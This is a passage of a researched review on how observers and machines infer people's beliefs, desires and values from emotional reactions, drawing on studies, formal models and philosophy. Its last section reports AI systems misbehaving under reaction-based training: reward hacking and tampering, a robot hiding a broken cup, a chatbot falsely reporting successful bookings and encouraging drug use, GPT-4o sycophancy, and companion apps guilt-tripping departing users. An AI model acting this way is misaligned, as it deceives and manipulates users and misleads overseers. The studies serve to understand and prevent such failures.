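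Surprise helped children no more than it had helped the adults who saw the blended faces. In *Children's ability to infer beliefs and desires from emotional reactions* (Wu, Baker and colleagues, 2015), children with an average age of 5.9 years assumed that people who looked pleased had been right and people who looked displeased had been wrong. They did not take a surprised face as a sign that someone had been wrong, or its absence as a sign that they had been right. Their assumption would lead them to think that someone who correctly predicted a disaster, and looked displeased when it happened, had been wrong.

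*Expecting the Unexpected* reports that infants of 12 to 18 months may already learn from other people's surprise. They normally looked longer at an improbable outcome than a probable one, but this difference shrank or reversed after they saw someone act surprised. The researchers concluded that infants treat another person's surprise as a sign of a failed prediction and revise their own expectations. If so, infants can use surprise to learn about the world years before children reliably use it to say what someone believed. But the evidence comes from looking times, which are hard to interpret, and the effect was clearest when infants saw the unsurprised person first.

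### Predicting twenty emotions

To infer beliefs and desires from a reaction, an observer first needs to know which emotions to expect from different beliefs and desires. Houlihan and colleagues built a detailed model of those expectations from *Golden Balls*, a British television show. At the end of the show, two players promise each other that they will share a pot of money, then each secretly chooses to split or steal it. If both split, each takes half. If only one steals, that player takes everything, and if both steal, neither gets anything.

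The model begins by inferring a player's motives from their choice. Leaving out reputation and the way the model scales sums of money, an outcome is worth

U = w₁M − w₂A − w₃B

to the player, where M is the money they win, A is how far they finish ahead of the other player, and B is how far they finish behind. The weights express how much the player cares about each. Take a pot of 1 and a player with weights of 1, 0.7 and 0.5. For this player, sharing the pot is worth 0.5, stealing all of it 0.3, losing all of it to the other player −0.5, and mutual theft 0. They will do better by splitting only if they think there is more than a 71% chance that the other player will split too. An observer who sees someone split can therefore infer that they probably care about fairness and also trust the other player.

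Next, the model calculates how the player would appraise the result. It compares the outcome with what the player expected and with what would have happened if either player had chosen differently. It does this for money, fairness, and how much the player cares about what the audience will think of them. Finally, it converts the appraisals into predicted strengths for 20 emotions, including envy, guilt, relief and gratitude. Houlihan and colleagues fitted this last step to 554 people's predictions of how players would feel.

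To test the model, another 1,512 people made predictions about 20 new players, each shown with a photograph and a short description such as "Software engineer at Google". The model scored 0.85 for agreement with these predictions, where 1 is perfect. A version that could not infer motives from the player's choice scored 0.76, and one in which players cared only about money scored 0.66. People expected about as much joy from players who shared the pot as from players who stole it all and won twice as much. A machine that assumed joy depends only on money would wrongly conclude that both kinds of player had won similar amounts.

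Reverse appraisal should be more precise when it can distinguish many emotions. If two players each steal the pot, and one looks guilty while the other looks delighted, the guilty one probably cares more about fairness. But the model learned what observers expected players to feel, and Houlihan and colleagues did not compare those expectations with what any player felt. The model also adjusts for each player based on the impressions other people formed from a photograph and a job title, so it may reproduce stereotypes.

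### The coffee or the cup

Sometimes an observer knows what upset someone but not why it mattered. *What Do You Care About* (Luo, Dastani and colleagues, 2023) proposes a method for such cases that uses logic instead of probabilities. In its example, a robot sees its user drop a cup of coffee and become distressed. The user might care about the cup or about the coffee. Later, the user drops an empty cup and is not distressed. The robot concludes that the user does not care about the cup, so the earlier distress must have been about the coffee.

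Luo and colleagues define each emotion in terms of beliefs and values. For joy, the definition is

joy(a, v) = B(v is true now, and was false before a) and Val(v)

A person is joyful about action a with respect to v if they value v and believe that a brought it about. When the robot cannot determine which v is involved, it records only that the person values at least one of the action's possible results.

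The robot then builds arguments for and against each candidate. The user's distress over the full cup supports two rival arguments, that they value the cup and that they value the coffee. Their calm reaction to the empty cup supports a third argument that blocks the first, which leaves the coffee. A later observation could defeat this third argument, so the robot must reconsider as it sees more.

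This is a good way to choose what to look for next, and it resembles Kubala's suggestion of watching what Rafael does after the football tournament ends. But Luo and colleagues only propose it and report no experiment. A missing reaction is also usually weaker evidence than this reasoning implies. Suppose that when an empty cup falls, someone who cares about the cup shows distress 70% of the time, and someone who cares only about the coffee does so 5% of the time. If the two explanations were equally likely beforehand, a calm reaction makes it 76% likely that the person cares only about the coffee. And if the cup landed on a rug without breaking, even an owner who loved it would have had little reason to be upset.

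The method also allows each emotion only one cause, so it could not represent a user who was upset about both the cup and the coffee. "Value" in this model means something close to a goal or desire, and the user might care about the coffee only until they had drunk it.

### What an observer needs to know

All these methods require the observer to know which event, and which aspect of it, the person is reacting to. Ong and colleagues point out that anger about a bad result differs from anger about the unfair process that led to it, and that the usual models do not represent this difference. For example, an owner whose robot breaks a cup may be angry about losing the cup or about the robot ignoring an instruction to leave it alone.

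The observer must also know what the person saw and believed. If the owner heard the crash from another room and assumed a chipped mug had broken, their calm face is no evidence of how they feel about the cup their friend made. Ong and colleagues give the example of Bob, who hears that Sally has received an excellent performance review. If Bob wrongly thinks Sally already knew, he will not expect her to be surprised. Grace had only four combinations of possible beliefs and desires, two of each. Ten yes-or-no questions about what someone believes and ten about what they want would produce more than a million combinations.

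Finally, the observer must know how the person expresses emotion. If the robot applied the excitable owner's probabilities to someone who frowns at every loud noise, it would be 84% confident that this person cared about the cup, even though the frown was no evidence of that.

People often cope with these difficulties by relying on the situation more than the face. *Face and context integration in emotion inference is limited and variable* (Goel, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) used 604 photographs of professional actors, each paired with a description of the scene the actor was playing. The researchers compared people's judgments of 13 emotions with three models: one based on the face, one on the situation, and one that combined the two using Bayes' rule. The situation alone predicted people's judgments as well as the combination did, and sometimes better, while the face alone was not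 enough to predict them. People made more use of faces for emotions whose expressions they often see, such as happiness. They also differed in how much they relied on each source, and these differences were moderately stable over two weeks.

Relying on the situation may be a sensible way to guess an emotion, but it defeats the purpose of reverse appraisal. Broken cups upset most people, so an observer might assume that the owner is upset and infer that the owner cared about the cup. The observer has then learned nothing about the owner, because only the part of the judgment based on the owner's own reaction can show how this owner differs from other people.

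### Tests of language models

Language models are trained on a lot of writing about how people feel and why, so they might supply the background knowledge that reverse appraisal needs. Gandhi and colleagues tested three models from 2023 and 2024 on 1,280 questions, many of which required this kind of inference. In one example, a student called Amy gets into her local state college but not a private one, and is joyful, and the model has to infer which she wanted to attend. When asked to reason step by step, GPT-4 agreed with the majority of human participants about the characters' goals 89% of the time, compared with 71% without that instruction. Individual participants agreed with the majority 86% of the time.

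Models were weaker on some other appraisals. Claude 3.5 agreed with the majority 61% of the time about whether a character felt safe, compared with 70% for individual participants and 50% for guessing. Adding a picture of the character's face did not always help. In one set of stories, Claude's agreement about what had happened fell from 87% to 73% when the picture was added.

Yeo and Jaidka tested four small models, including OpenAI's o3-mini, on stories with the same structure as the split-or-steal game. The models were given only what a character felt and had to infer what had happened and how the character appraised it. They generally inferred that happy characters had achieved their goals, but had difficulty linking particular emotions to who was responsible. They also associated both anger and disappointment with a character who had cooperated and been betrayed. Yeo and Jaidka interpret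 this as confusion between two distinct emotions, but human observers in Houlihan and colleagues' study also expected betrayed players to be disappointed, so the models' answers may have been right.

*Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) looked for signs of appraisal inside models. Simple statistical tools could read appraisal scores from the later layers but not the earlier ones. The information is therefore present, but this alone doesn't show that the models use it to work out what someone feels.

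*CAREBench* (2026) is a larger test that compares models' inferences with what people said about their own experiences. Sun, Gross and colleagues had 1,000 people describe a recent emotional event, explain how they had appraised it, rate it on 22 appraisal dimensions and report their emotions. Other people then read 500 of these accounts, with five readers for each, and tried to infer the same things. The researchers gave the same task to six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The stronger models matched or beat the human observers on some parts but were worse at explaining people's appraisals and at recognising positive emotions. None of the models captured well how much people's appraisals of the same event differ.

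The result for explanations is less certain than the others because the researchers scored each explanation by how closely it resembled the person's own text, so a model could lose points for a correct explanation worded differently. Sun and colleagues also found that the models best at predicting emotions were not always the most responsive to changes in a person's appraisal, which suggests that some relied on familiar associations between events and feelings. Such a model might correctly predict that a broken cup upset its owner, but make the same prediction when the owner was glad to be rid of it.

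## From desires to values: the assumptions required

To infer from a frown that an owner cares about a cup, an observer has to assume something about how people behave when they care about things. A machine that watched the owner for years would still need such assumptions. In 2018, Mindermann and Armstrong proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that no amount of observation is enough by itself to work out both what an agent wants and how well the agent acts on it.

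### Many explanations for the same behaviour

Mindermann and Armstrong's model of a person has two parts. The reward, R, is a number for how good each action would be for the person in each situation. The planner, p, turns that reward into a policy, π, the rule for what the person does in each situation:

p(R) = π

The planner includes all of the person's skill, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour π and has to work out both the planner p and the reward R. Any reward can fit the behaviour with a suitable planner, because one possible planner ignores the reward and does whatever the person does.

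Suppose an owner always keeps the friend's cup on a high shelf, never at the edge of the table. Here are two opposite rewards:

| Action | R (wants the cup whole) | −R (wants the cup broken) |
|---|---|---|
| High shelf | +1 | −1 |
| Edge of the table | −1 | +1 |

An owner who wants the cup whole, and always picks the action with the highest reward, uses the shelf. So does an owner who wants the cup broken and always picks the action with the lowest reward. The same trick works for planners that are neither perfect nor perfectly bad. Let −p be the planner that treats any reward the way p would treat its negative. Then

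(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R) = π

A realistic account of someone, including their forgetfulness and bias, therefore has a counterpart in which the person wants the opposite of everything and plans in the opposite way. Both accounts predict the same action in every situation, so further observation cannot separate them. A robot that adopted the wrong one would smash the cup to help the person. The researchers who trained cars on drivers' pulses and brain waves had to make a similar choice between a plus and a minus sign.

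Scientists usually prefer the simplest of several rival explanations, a rule known as Occam's razor. Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Turning (p, R) into (−p, −R) takes little more than two minus signs, so their programs are almost equally long.

Some absurd explanations are probably even simpler than the right one. One is that people are perfectly rational and want only to do exactly what they do, so R is 1 for whichever action they take and 0 for the rest. This needs little more than a description of their behaviour. A sensible account would also have to specify how strongly each bias affects them, including why an irrelevant number seems to change what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Mindermann and Armstrong argue for this last point but do not prove it, so it is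 less secure than the argument about minus signs. All such comparisons also depend on using a reasonable programming language.

One could object that nobody is like the reversed owner, who longs to smash a cup and always fails. Armstrong (2019), in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, replies that this seems obvious only because people understand one another by empathy. People can easily imagine someone with ordinary wishes and a few biases, but a machine without empathy would need a long description of what humans find natural. Armstrong concludes that having a preference is an interpretation that observers adopt, not a fact about the person. That goes further than the proof, which shows only that behaviour is not enough to establish what someone prefers. There could still be a fact about what they prefer, perhaps in how the brain produces the behaviour.

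Looking inside the person requires assumptions too. An appendix to the longer version of the paper, *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), describes Alice, who is playing poker against Bob. Only one unlikely pair of cards could beat her hand, but Bob has been betting confidently. She calls his bet. She may want the money and think, based on the cards, that she is probably ahead. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think, based on his confidence, that he has the better hand. If Alice were a computer program, someone could read the code to see whether her estimate came from the cards or from Bob's betting. But that works only if the parts of the program do what their names suggest, and the parts of a brain have no such names. Neuroscientists can decide what a voltage stands for only by relating it to what people say and do, which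 brings back the original problem of interpreting behavior.

### Treating a reaction as a choice

Most systems that learn rewards assume that people tend to choose what is better for them, which rules out people who tend to choose what is worse. The Boltzmann formula makes this assumption whenever β is positive. But it treats mistakes as random, so a mistake that someone makes every day looks like a preference. Researchers could add known biases one at a time, though Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that this might miss important ones. They favour assuming that people make good use of limited time and attention, which could explain many biases together.

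Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, extend the Boltzmann formula to many kinds of feedback. The designer specifies the set of options, C, that the person was choosing from, and a grounding function, ψ, that matches each option to something the robot might do. The probability that the person picks option c is then

P(c) = exp(β · r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β · r(ψ(c′)))

where r is the reward for what the robot does, and the sum runs over every option c′ in C.

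Suppose an owner switches the robot off as it reaches for the cup, so that it stops where it is. If the owner had done nothing, the robot would have finished the movement. Say that stopping is worth 0, and that finishing is equally likely to be worth −2 (because the cup would break) or +1. With β at 1, the owner would press the switch 88% of the time if finishing were bad and 27% of the time if it were good. So when the owner presses it, the probability that finishing would have been bad rises from 50% to 77%.

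Jeon and colleagues also apply the method to information that people "leak" without meaning to. If shoes are lined up by the front door, somebody probably wanted them there, and if a carpet is spotless, people have probably been walking around it. Both kinds of evidence come from choices, but nobody chooses to flinch, so there is no set of options. A flinch also has no effect on the robot unless a designer has made the robot respond to it.

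The closest match is their treatment of praise and punishment. They cite evidence that people judge a robot by how well it does compared with what they expected. They therefore take a punishment to mean that the person would have preferred the expected behaviour to the actual one. If frowns work in the same way, then

P(frown) = 1 / (1 + exp(β(r − V)))

where r is the value of what the robot did and V is the value of what the owner expected. Since r − V is the signed prediction error, frowns become more likely as outcomes become more disappointing. This is plausible for frowns but wrong for flinches, which a loud noise or a pleasant surprise can also cause. The formula also predicts that people frown half the time when everything goes exactly as expected. A designer could adjust it to match how often people really frown, but it would then describe a reflex, and the idea that people choose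 well would no longer justify it.

That idea lets a robot learn from an off switch without calibration. But the robot has to learn from examples what an involuntary reaction means. Cui and colleagues' model of people watching the bus fits such reactions better, because it gives the probability of each expression without assuming that anyone chose it.

Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that their method will not suit every kind of feedback. It works best for deliberate expressions, provided the designer correctly specifies the options the person is choosing between. For example, a host who smiles when a robot spills the soup is choosing between smiling and embarrassing the guests. If the robot is designed to treat the choice as one between praise and criticism, it will infer that it should spill the soup again.

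### Emotions as the missing assumption

Armstrong calls an assumption normative if it separates explanations that predict the same behaviour. *Normative assumptions*, an essay on where to find them, suggests that people's emotions can help, with regret as the main example. Someone who says "I shouldn't have done that!" implies that the outcome was bad for them, while someone who says they knew at the time that it was the wrong decision implies that their planning was at fault.

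A machine that assumes regret is accurate can infer that an owner who regrets leaving a cup on the edge of the table wants the cup whole. It can then judge from the owner's behaviour how good they are at protecting the cup. It would treat a smoker who regrets every cigarette as someone whose planning keeps failing, not as someone who wants to smoke.

Armstrong also considers anchoring, the tendency to offer less for something after hearing a low number, even one that has nothing to do with its price. Imagine three sales. In one, the buyer hears a random low number. In another, the seller insults the buyer. In the third, the seller does so while the whole exchange is broadcast to the world. Suppose that each time the buyer offers £12 for something they would otherwise have bought for £20. Armstrong would call the £8 drop a bias after the random number and perfectly rational after the public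 insult, with the private insult somewhere in between. (Armstrong is guessing that insults lower offers, but the argument requires only that they could.)

The buyer behaves identically in all three sales, so something other than behaviour must explain the verdicts. Armstrong traces them to emotions and to the stories people tell about themselves. Public humiliation stirs up strong feelings and matters to people's self-image, whereas a random number in a quiet room does neither. A reader points out in a comment on the essay that behaviour alone can never rule out the possibility that someone enjoys being anchored and gladly pays for it.

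A difficulty with this proposal is that emotional reactions are themselves part of how people behave. A full account of the owner has to explain the frowns as well as the shelf, and the reversed account can. Suppose that g describes how rewards produce reactions, so that the observed reaction is x = g(R). Let g′ be the function that treats any reward the way g would treat its negative. Then

g′(−R) = g(R) = x

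An owner who wants the cup whole and frowns when things go badly behaves exactly like one who wants it broken and frowns when things go well. To tell them apart, the machine has to assume that frowns go with bad outcomes. Asking the owner doesn't avoid the problem, because the answer is also behaviour that the machine has to interpret. Armstrong notes that people sometimes lie or mislead, and that a database of labelled lies would only be another way of asking people.

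Armstrong accepts that everything used to train a machine consists of human answers of some sort, but argues that some ways of using them are better than others. A normative assumption should be judged by whether people would be comfortable with the definition of values it produces. By that standard, assuming that regret is usually accurate does fairly well, while assuming that people want whatever they do does badly, because it counts every accident and relapse as something the person wanted.

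This seems right but leaves a lot open. Armstrong acknowledges that people's stories about themselves are inconsistent and that different cultures would resolve the inconsistencies differently. As a practical approach, Armstrong suggests first deciding which emotions and stories matter, then training a machine to recognise them and use them to interpret what people say. Armstrong expects this to work better than letting the machine find its own categories, but reports no test.

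### Feelings as evidence about values

People also have to work out their own values. Someone may be sure they want to live in the countryside, then move there and find that they are bored. In *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap*, Wentworth and Lorell argue that people have beliefs about their values and revise them in response to evidence, as they do other beliefs. On this view, the evidence is felt reward, signals such as enjoyment or disgust, which are distinct from the values themselves.

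Their example is a person trying escamoles, a Mexican dish. It tastes good, so the person starts to think well of it. Then somebody explains that escamoles are ant larvae. The person pictures them squirming, feels disgusted, and thinks less of the dish. Next, somebody else says that escamoles are very healthy. The person feels nothing in response, but thinks better of the dish because they already value health. Finally, the person reflects that the idea of putting any insect in their mouth automatically disgusts them. The disgust is therefore weaker evidence about their values than it seemed, so they partly reverse the earlier downgrade.

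Suppose there is a 30% chance that eating larvae conflicts with a person's values and, independently, a 50% chance that they have an automatic aversion to insects. Either one is enough to cause disgust, and nothing else causes it. If the person feels disgust, the probability of a conflict with their values rises from 30% to 46%. If they then discover that they have the automatic aversion, the probability falls back to 30%, an effect statisticians call explaining away. It doesn't fall below 30% because the aversion would cause disgust whether or not the person also had a real objection to eating larvae, so discovering it isn't evidence that they have none.

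A household robot could reason the same way about its owner's fear of spiders, but it would need to know which causes of a feeling have nothing to do with the owner's values. The pleasant taste of the larvae presumably has a built-in cause, and so does a parent's love for a child. Few parents who learned about the biology of attachment would conclude that their love was no evidence of their values. Treating the disgust as a malfunction and the love as a value is another normative assumption.

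Wentworth and Lorell's account leaves out whether an agent endorses the rewards it feels. Suppose someone feels pleasure whenever they hurt people, but disapproves of this and avoids doing it. If felt reward is evidence of value, the pleasure suggests that they value cruelty. On Wentworth and Lorell's account, this sadist can explain away that evidence because they know the pleasure comes from a built-in response. But another sadist could feel the same pleasure, know just as much about where it comes from, and be happy to be that way. Explaining away gives the same result for both, though only the second seems to value cruelty.

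A follow-up essay, *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, compares a drug rush to a fault in a television. If half the screen suddenly turns blue, viewers assume that the set is broken, not that half of the object on the screen has become a blue square. Likewise, people who feel a drug rush can assume that something is interfering with their rewards. A comment on the essay objects that some users call the drug awesome and plan to take it again. They get the same rush as those who say the drug hijacked them, but they like the idea of themselves pursuing it.

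### Desires that people disown

Sen (1985) argues in *The Standard of Living* that desiring something is not the same as valuing it. It makes sense to desire something because one values it, but it would be strange to give desire as the reason for valuing it. There is also no contradiction in desiring something without valuing it at all.

Frankfurt's account of caring suggests asking whether a person would want to keep a desire. The smoker who is trying to quit would not, and the owner who is afraid of spiders would gladly take a pill that removed the fear. The owner would lose nothing they care about, except perhaps some protection where spiders are dangerous.

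The answer may depend on when someone asks. The comment on drugs describes a person whose allergy pill makes them increasingly tired. At first the tiredness gets in the way of what they want to do, but eventually they may decide that they don't care about their work and want to sleep. A smoker may likewise disown her craving in the morning and defend it at night. Since values are lasting, her answers over several weeks would be much better evidence of them than either answer alone.

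An unwanted prejudice is harder to detect. Arpaly (2002), in *Moral Worth*, mentions people with liberal views who cross the road when someone of another race appears. A system that tracked their pulse and gaze might infer that they value keeping their distance, and plan their walks accordingly. Many of them would be appalled by this. But they may never have noticed their habit, and then, unlike in the smoker's case, the system would have no regret to record.

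A person's reaction can reveal a prejudice that they would reject on reflection. *Inverse enkrasia and the real self* describes a family of views on which conduct can reveal people's true values even if they do not endorse those values or know that they have them. On these views, the prejudice might be part of who the person really is. If values are instead what someone would stand by on reflection, the prejudice is not one of their values, but the reaction still reveals something that they would probably want to know about and change.

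### Getting used to deprivation

Some people no longer react to things that are bad for them. Sen describes a person who is poor, exploited, overworked and ill, but whom religion, propaganda or cultural pressure has made content. It would be hard to believe that this person is doing well just because they are content. Sen adds that people can still value something they have learnt to be happy without.

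Prediction errors show how this could mislead a machine. Suppose someone expects a day to be worth 10 and it turns out to be worth 2, a signed error of −8. If every day is worth 2, and they move their expectation halfway towards the outcome each time, the error on the fifth day is only −0.5. A system that treated disappointment as the sign of a problem would soon stop detecting one, even though the person's life had not improved.

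Asking the person might not help either, because deprivation can change what people say they want. In *Sour grapes* (2016), Elster calls preferences "adaptive" when they have adjusted to what is possible. The title comes from the fable of a fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. If all that matters is satisfying preferences, keeping the grapes from the fox does no harm, even though the only reason he doesn't want them is that he is convinced he can't have them. Elster also argues that if preferences adapted without limit, people would be satisfied whatever anyone did, so their preferences couldn't be used to decide what to do for them.

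*In defense of adaptive preferences* (2009) argues that many adaptive preferences are fully rational, and that the person's own appraisal of a preference distinguishes the good ones from the bad. A pianist who injures a hand and comes to love composing may know exactly what caused the change and still be glad of it, while the fox who thinks the grapes are sour because he can't reach them would probably not be glad to learn why he thinks so.

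This test works well for the pianist but less well for Sen's example, because the same conditioning could have shaped the person's appraisal. Asking again after they had lived for a while with enough food and rest would be more informative. A machine that only observes people in their present circumstances cannot make that comparison.

### Feelings that are wiser than principles

So far, this section has treated a person's considered judgment as the standard for assessing their feelings. Mark Twain's novel *The Adventures of Huckleberry Finn* contains a famous case in which this would be a mistake. Huck has been helping his friend Jim escape from slavery, which Huck and everyone around him believe is stealing from Jim's owner, Miss Watson. He sets off in a canoe to turn Jim in, but Jim calls after him that he is the best friend Jim has ever had, and Huck feels sick. When two men hunting for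 runaways ask whether the man on his raft is black or white, Huck says that he is white. Afterwards, he thinks he has done wrong and blames his own weakness.

Bennett (1974), in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn*, points out that all of Huck's arguments favor handing Jim over, and only his sympathy opposes it. A machine that relied on Huck's stated principles rather than his feelings would have helped him betray Jim. Bennett compares Huck with Heinrich Himmler, who directed the Nazi concentration camps. Himmler suffered from nausea and stomach convulsions, which his physician attributed to inner conflict. He acted on his principles anyway, although his nausea was a better guide than they were.

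Huck is also a problem for the assumption that regret is accurate. He feels "bad and low" after lying to save Jim, so a machine that relied on regret would conclude that he wanted Jim caught. Huck then realises that he would have felt just as bad if he had given Jim up, so his regret would have counted against either choice.

Arpaly thinks Huck's reluctance may be more than soft-heartedness. On her reading, spending time with Jim has led Huck to see him as a person like himself, though he never puts this into words. He even finds himself apologising to Jim, which would be unthinkable if he really saw Jim as less than human. His reluctance is then a response to the fact that makes slavery wrong. If it were only a reflex, like people's fondness for animals with big eyes, it would not deserve the same credit. A recording of his pulse on the river would look the same either way, so to tell the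 two apart, an observer would need to know what else made him hesitate.

Huck's gut reaction is better than his stated beliefs, while the gut reaction of the people who cross the road is worse than their stated beliefs. Readers can tell which reaction to trust because they already think that slavery and racial prejudice are wrong. A machine could not learn which to trust from how strong either reaction was, how long it lasted, or how well it fitted with the person's other emotions.

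Bennett advises letting feelings and principles correct each other. Sympathy can show that a principle is intolerable. Seeing a man die in a gas attack led the poet Wilfred Owen to reject the idea that it is sweet and fitting to die for one's country. But people should not always follow their sympathy. A mother may have to hand a screaming child to the doctor, and principles help people behave decently when they are angry or depressed and feel little sympathy for anyone.

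If this is right, Huck might, on reflection, stand by something very different from what he says on the raft. He has never asked himself whether one person can own another. If he did, with Jim beside him, he might change his mind about what he owes Miss Watson. A machine trying to learn his values would have to predict the result of thinking he has not yet done, which would require an assumption about what counts as thinking well.

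## What happens when a system is trained on reactions

Even if a machine has the right assumptions about what its owner's frowns mean, training it to avoid frowns could still go wrong, because it can prevent a frown without preventing what the owner would have frowned at. For example, a robot that drops a cup while its owner is out can avoid a frown by sweeping up the pieces before the owner comes home.

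### Misreading and exploitation

A system misreads a reaction if it draws the wrong conclusion about what caused the reaction or whether the reaction was positive or negative. For example, a robot might take a host's polite smile as praise for spilling the soup. A system exploits a reaction if it changes how people react without serving the value behind the reaction. A robot that hides a broken cup from its owner does this. It has correctly learned that the owner frowns at broken cups, but it prevents the frown while leaving the cup broken.

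*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) makes a similar distinction between reward gaming, in which a system exploits a flaw in how its designers specified the reward, and reward tampering, in which it interferes with the process that computes the reward. A better reward model can in principle fix gaming. But when the reward comes from someone's reactions, that person is part of the process that computes it, so distracting or misleading them is a form of tampering, and recording their reactions more accurately would not prevent it.

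Both problems are examples of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Frowns tend to follow mistakes as long as nobody is trying to reduce the number of frowns. A system that searches for ways to reduce frowns may find some that don't involve making fewer mistakes. Researchers call this reward hacking, which *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) defines as maximising a proxy, the measurable stand-in for a goal, while degrading or bypassing the goal itself. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that reward models learn what people approve of, which may differ from what benefits them.

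Some of this happens even if the system does nothing underhand. Suppose an owner's smiles at a meal depend equally on how good the meal is and on unrelated things, such as who else is at the table, and that both follow bell curves. If the robot picks a meal that scored 2 points above average for smiles, the meal itself was probably only about 1 point above average. Choosing by smiles still improves the cooking, but by less than you would expect from the scores. The problem is much worse if the robot can influence the unrelated things, for instance by serving dinner only when the owner's funniest friend is visiting.

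### Three ways to halve the reactions

A small model shows why the signal alone cannot reveal exploitation. Suppose a robot makes an error in 20% of its tasks, the owner notices 90% of the errors, and 80% of those noticed provoke a visible reaction. Leaving aside reactions to anything else, the owner reacts in

0.20 × 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.144

or 14.4% of tasks. Halving any one of the three numbers halves the result:

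| Change | Tasks with an error | Errors noticed | Noticed errors that provoke a reaction | Tasks with a reaction | Tasks with an error but no reaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 90% | 80% | 14.4% | 5.6% |
| Fewer errors | 10% | 90% | 80% | 7.2% | 2.8% |
| Fewer errors noticed | 20% | 45% | 80% | 7.2% | 12.8% |
| Lower expectations | 20% | 90% | 40% | 7.2% | 12.8% |

The robot could make fewer errors by gripping more carefully, or it could work when the owner is in another room so that they notice fewer errors. The owner's expectations may also fall without any strategy from the robot, because an owner who sees a cup break every week eventually stops reacting. If the robot loses a point for each reaction, all three changes can improve its score by the same amount. Training will then tend to produce whichever change is easiest to learn, and waiting for the owner to leave the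 kitchen may be much easier than learning to hold wet china.

Smiles have the same weakness. An owner may smile more because the robot is doing better work, because it tells jokes while doing the same poor work, or because an ordinary dinner is a pleasant surprise after months of spilled soup. A passenger's pulse may slow because the car is driving more safely, because they are watching a film instead of the road, or because they have got used to near misses. The sensor could be accurate in all these cases.

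### Feeds that follow engagement

Most of the evidence about systems that optimise human reactions involves clicks, ratings and written replies. These are more deliberate than a flinch, so the evidence can show how training on a proxy goes wrong, but not how often it would if the proxy were facial expressions or heart rate.

Social media feeds are the most familiar case. In 2023, Twitter's ranking software predicted whether a user would engage with each tweet, for example by replying, retweeting or lingering on it for at least two minutes. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues collected the first ten tweets this software chose for each of 806 users, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. They mixed the two sets and asked each user about every tweet, including whether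 the user wanted to see tweets like it.

Users judged the tweets the software chose to be angrier than the most recent tweets, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostile to the other political side, by 0.24. Reading them also made users feel angrier (0.27) and slightly happier (0.12). Overall, users were a little more likely to want the software's choices than the most recent tweets (0.06). But they were less likely to want the political tweets it chose (0.18 lower), even though Twitter's own experiments had found that the software made people spend more time on the site.

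Engagement was therefore some guide to what people wanted, but it failed for political tweets, where people seem to have engaged with things they would rather not have seen. This looks more like a mistake about what people wanted than exploitation. The study compared two feeds at a single point in time, so it does not show that the software changed anyone's habits or opinions.

### Chatbots that learn to please

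A feed can only choose from what people have posted, but a chatbot writes its own messages and can learn to write whatever wins approval. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration of what that could lead to. They trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to earn approval from users simulated by language models.

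In one setting, the model tried to book something such as a flight, but its booking tool failed. Users could not see the failure and disliked being told about it, and the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In another, users described a harmful temptation, such as taking drugs, and some approved when the model encouraged them. Even when only 2% of users approved, the model learned to encourage them while still giving sensible advice to everyone else. It could recognise them from hints about their character. Standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (flattering people and agreeing with them) found little or no change in the model.

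The researchers designed these settings so that harmful answers would win approval. The experiment shows that a system can learn to give such answers when training rewards them, but it does not show how often real people would reward them.

Companies have since reported results from real users. Han and colleagues trained a version of Meta's chatbot partly to attract heart reactions, and compared it with an otherwise identical version in a live test with at least a million prompts for each. Hearts rose by 28%, but the model's helpfulness score fell by 16%, and the share of its messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to receive a heart, because people often give one to the last message of a friendly chat. The model began saying goodbye to people who didn't want to leave, including one who had typed gibberish.

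The goodbyes appeared because the reward model wrongly treated a sign that a conversation was ending as something people loved. They probably don't explain most of the extra hearts, though. The chatbot also became more cheerful, and the largest gains were in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. Some users may have liked the new tone.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a more serious failure. In April 2025, the company released an update to its GPT-4o model that flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Among other changes, the update added a reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. In an early assessment, OpenAI judged that the changes together had weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Users who tried the model before its release had liked it, while some expert testers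 felt that something was slightly off. The company followed the users' judgment and released the update, then began withdrawing it three days later.

Not all sycophancy comes from this kind of training. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that training on preferences increases sycophancy when sycophantic answers are more common among high-reward answers than among the model's answers overall. If 30% of a model's answers flatter the user but 60% of its highest-scoring answers do, training towards high scores will produce more flattery. If only 20% of the highest-scoring answers flatter the user, this cause is absent.

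In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy after each stage of training in three openly documented models to find out when it appears. The models were trained to imitate example answers before they were trained on preferences. After the imitation stage, their sycophancy scores on all three tests were already at least 92% as high as they were after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. These models learned from prepared sets of preferences, not from the approval of the people they were talking to, so the results do not contradict OpenAI's account. But they suggest that removing user feedback would leave most of the sycophancy in such models.

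### Saying goodbye to a companion app

Companion apps offer friendship or romance with a chatbot, and many earn more when people keep talking. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied how these apps respond when someone tries to leave. They used GPT-4o to write a few ordinary messages followed by a farewell to each of six popular apps, and collected 200 replies from each. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of replies used emotional pressure, such as guilt or hints at a secret, with a range from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, a wellness companion called Flourish, never used emotional pressure.

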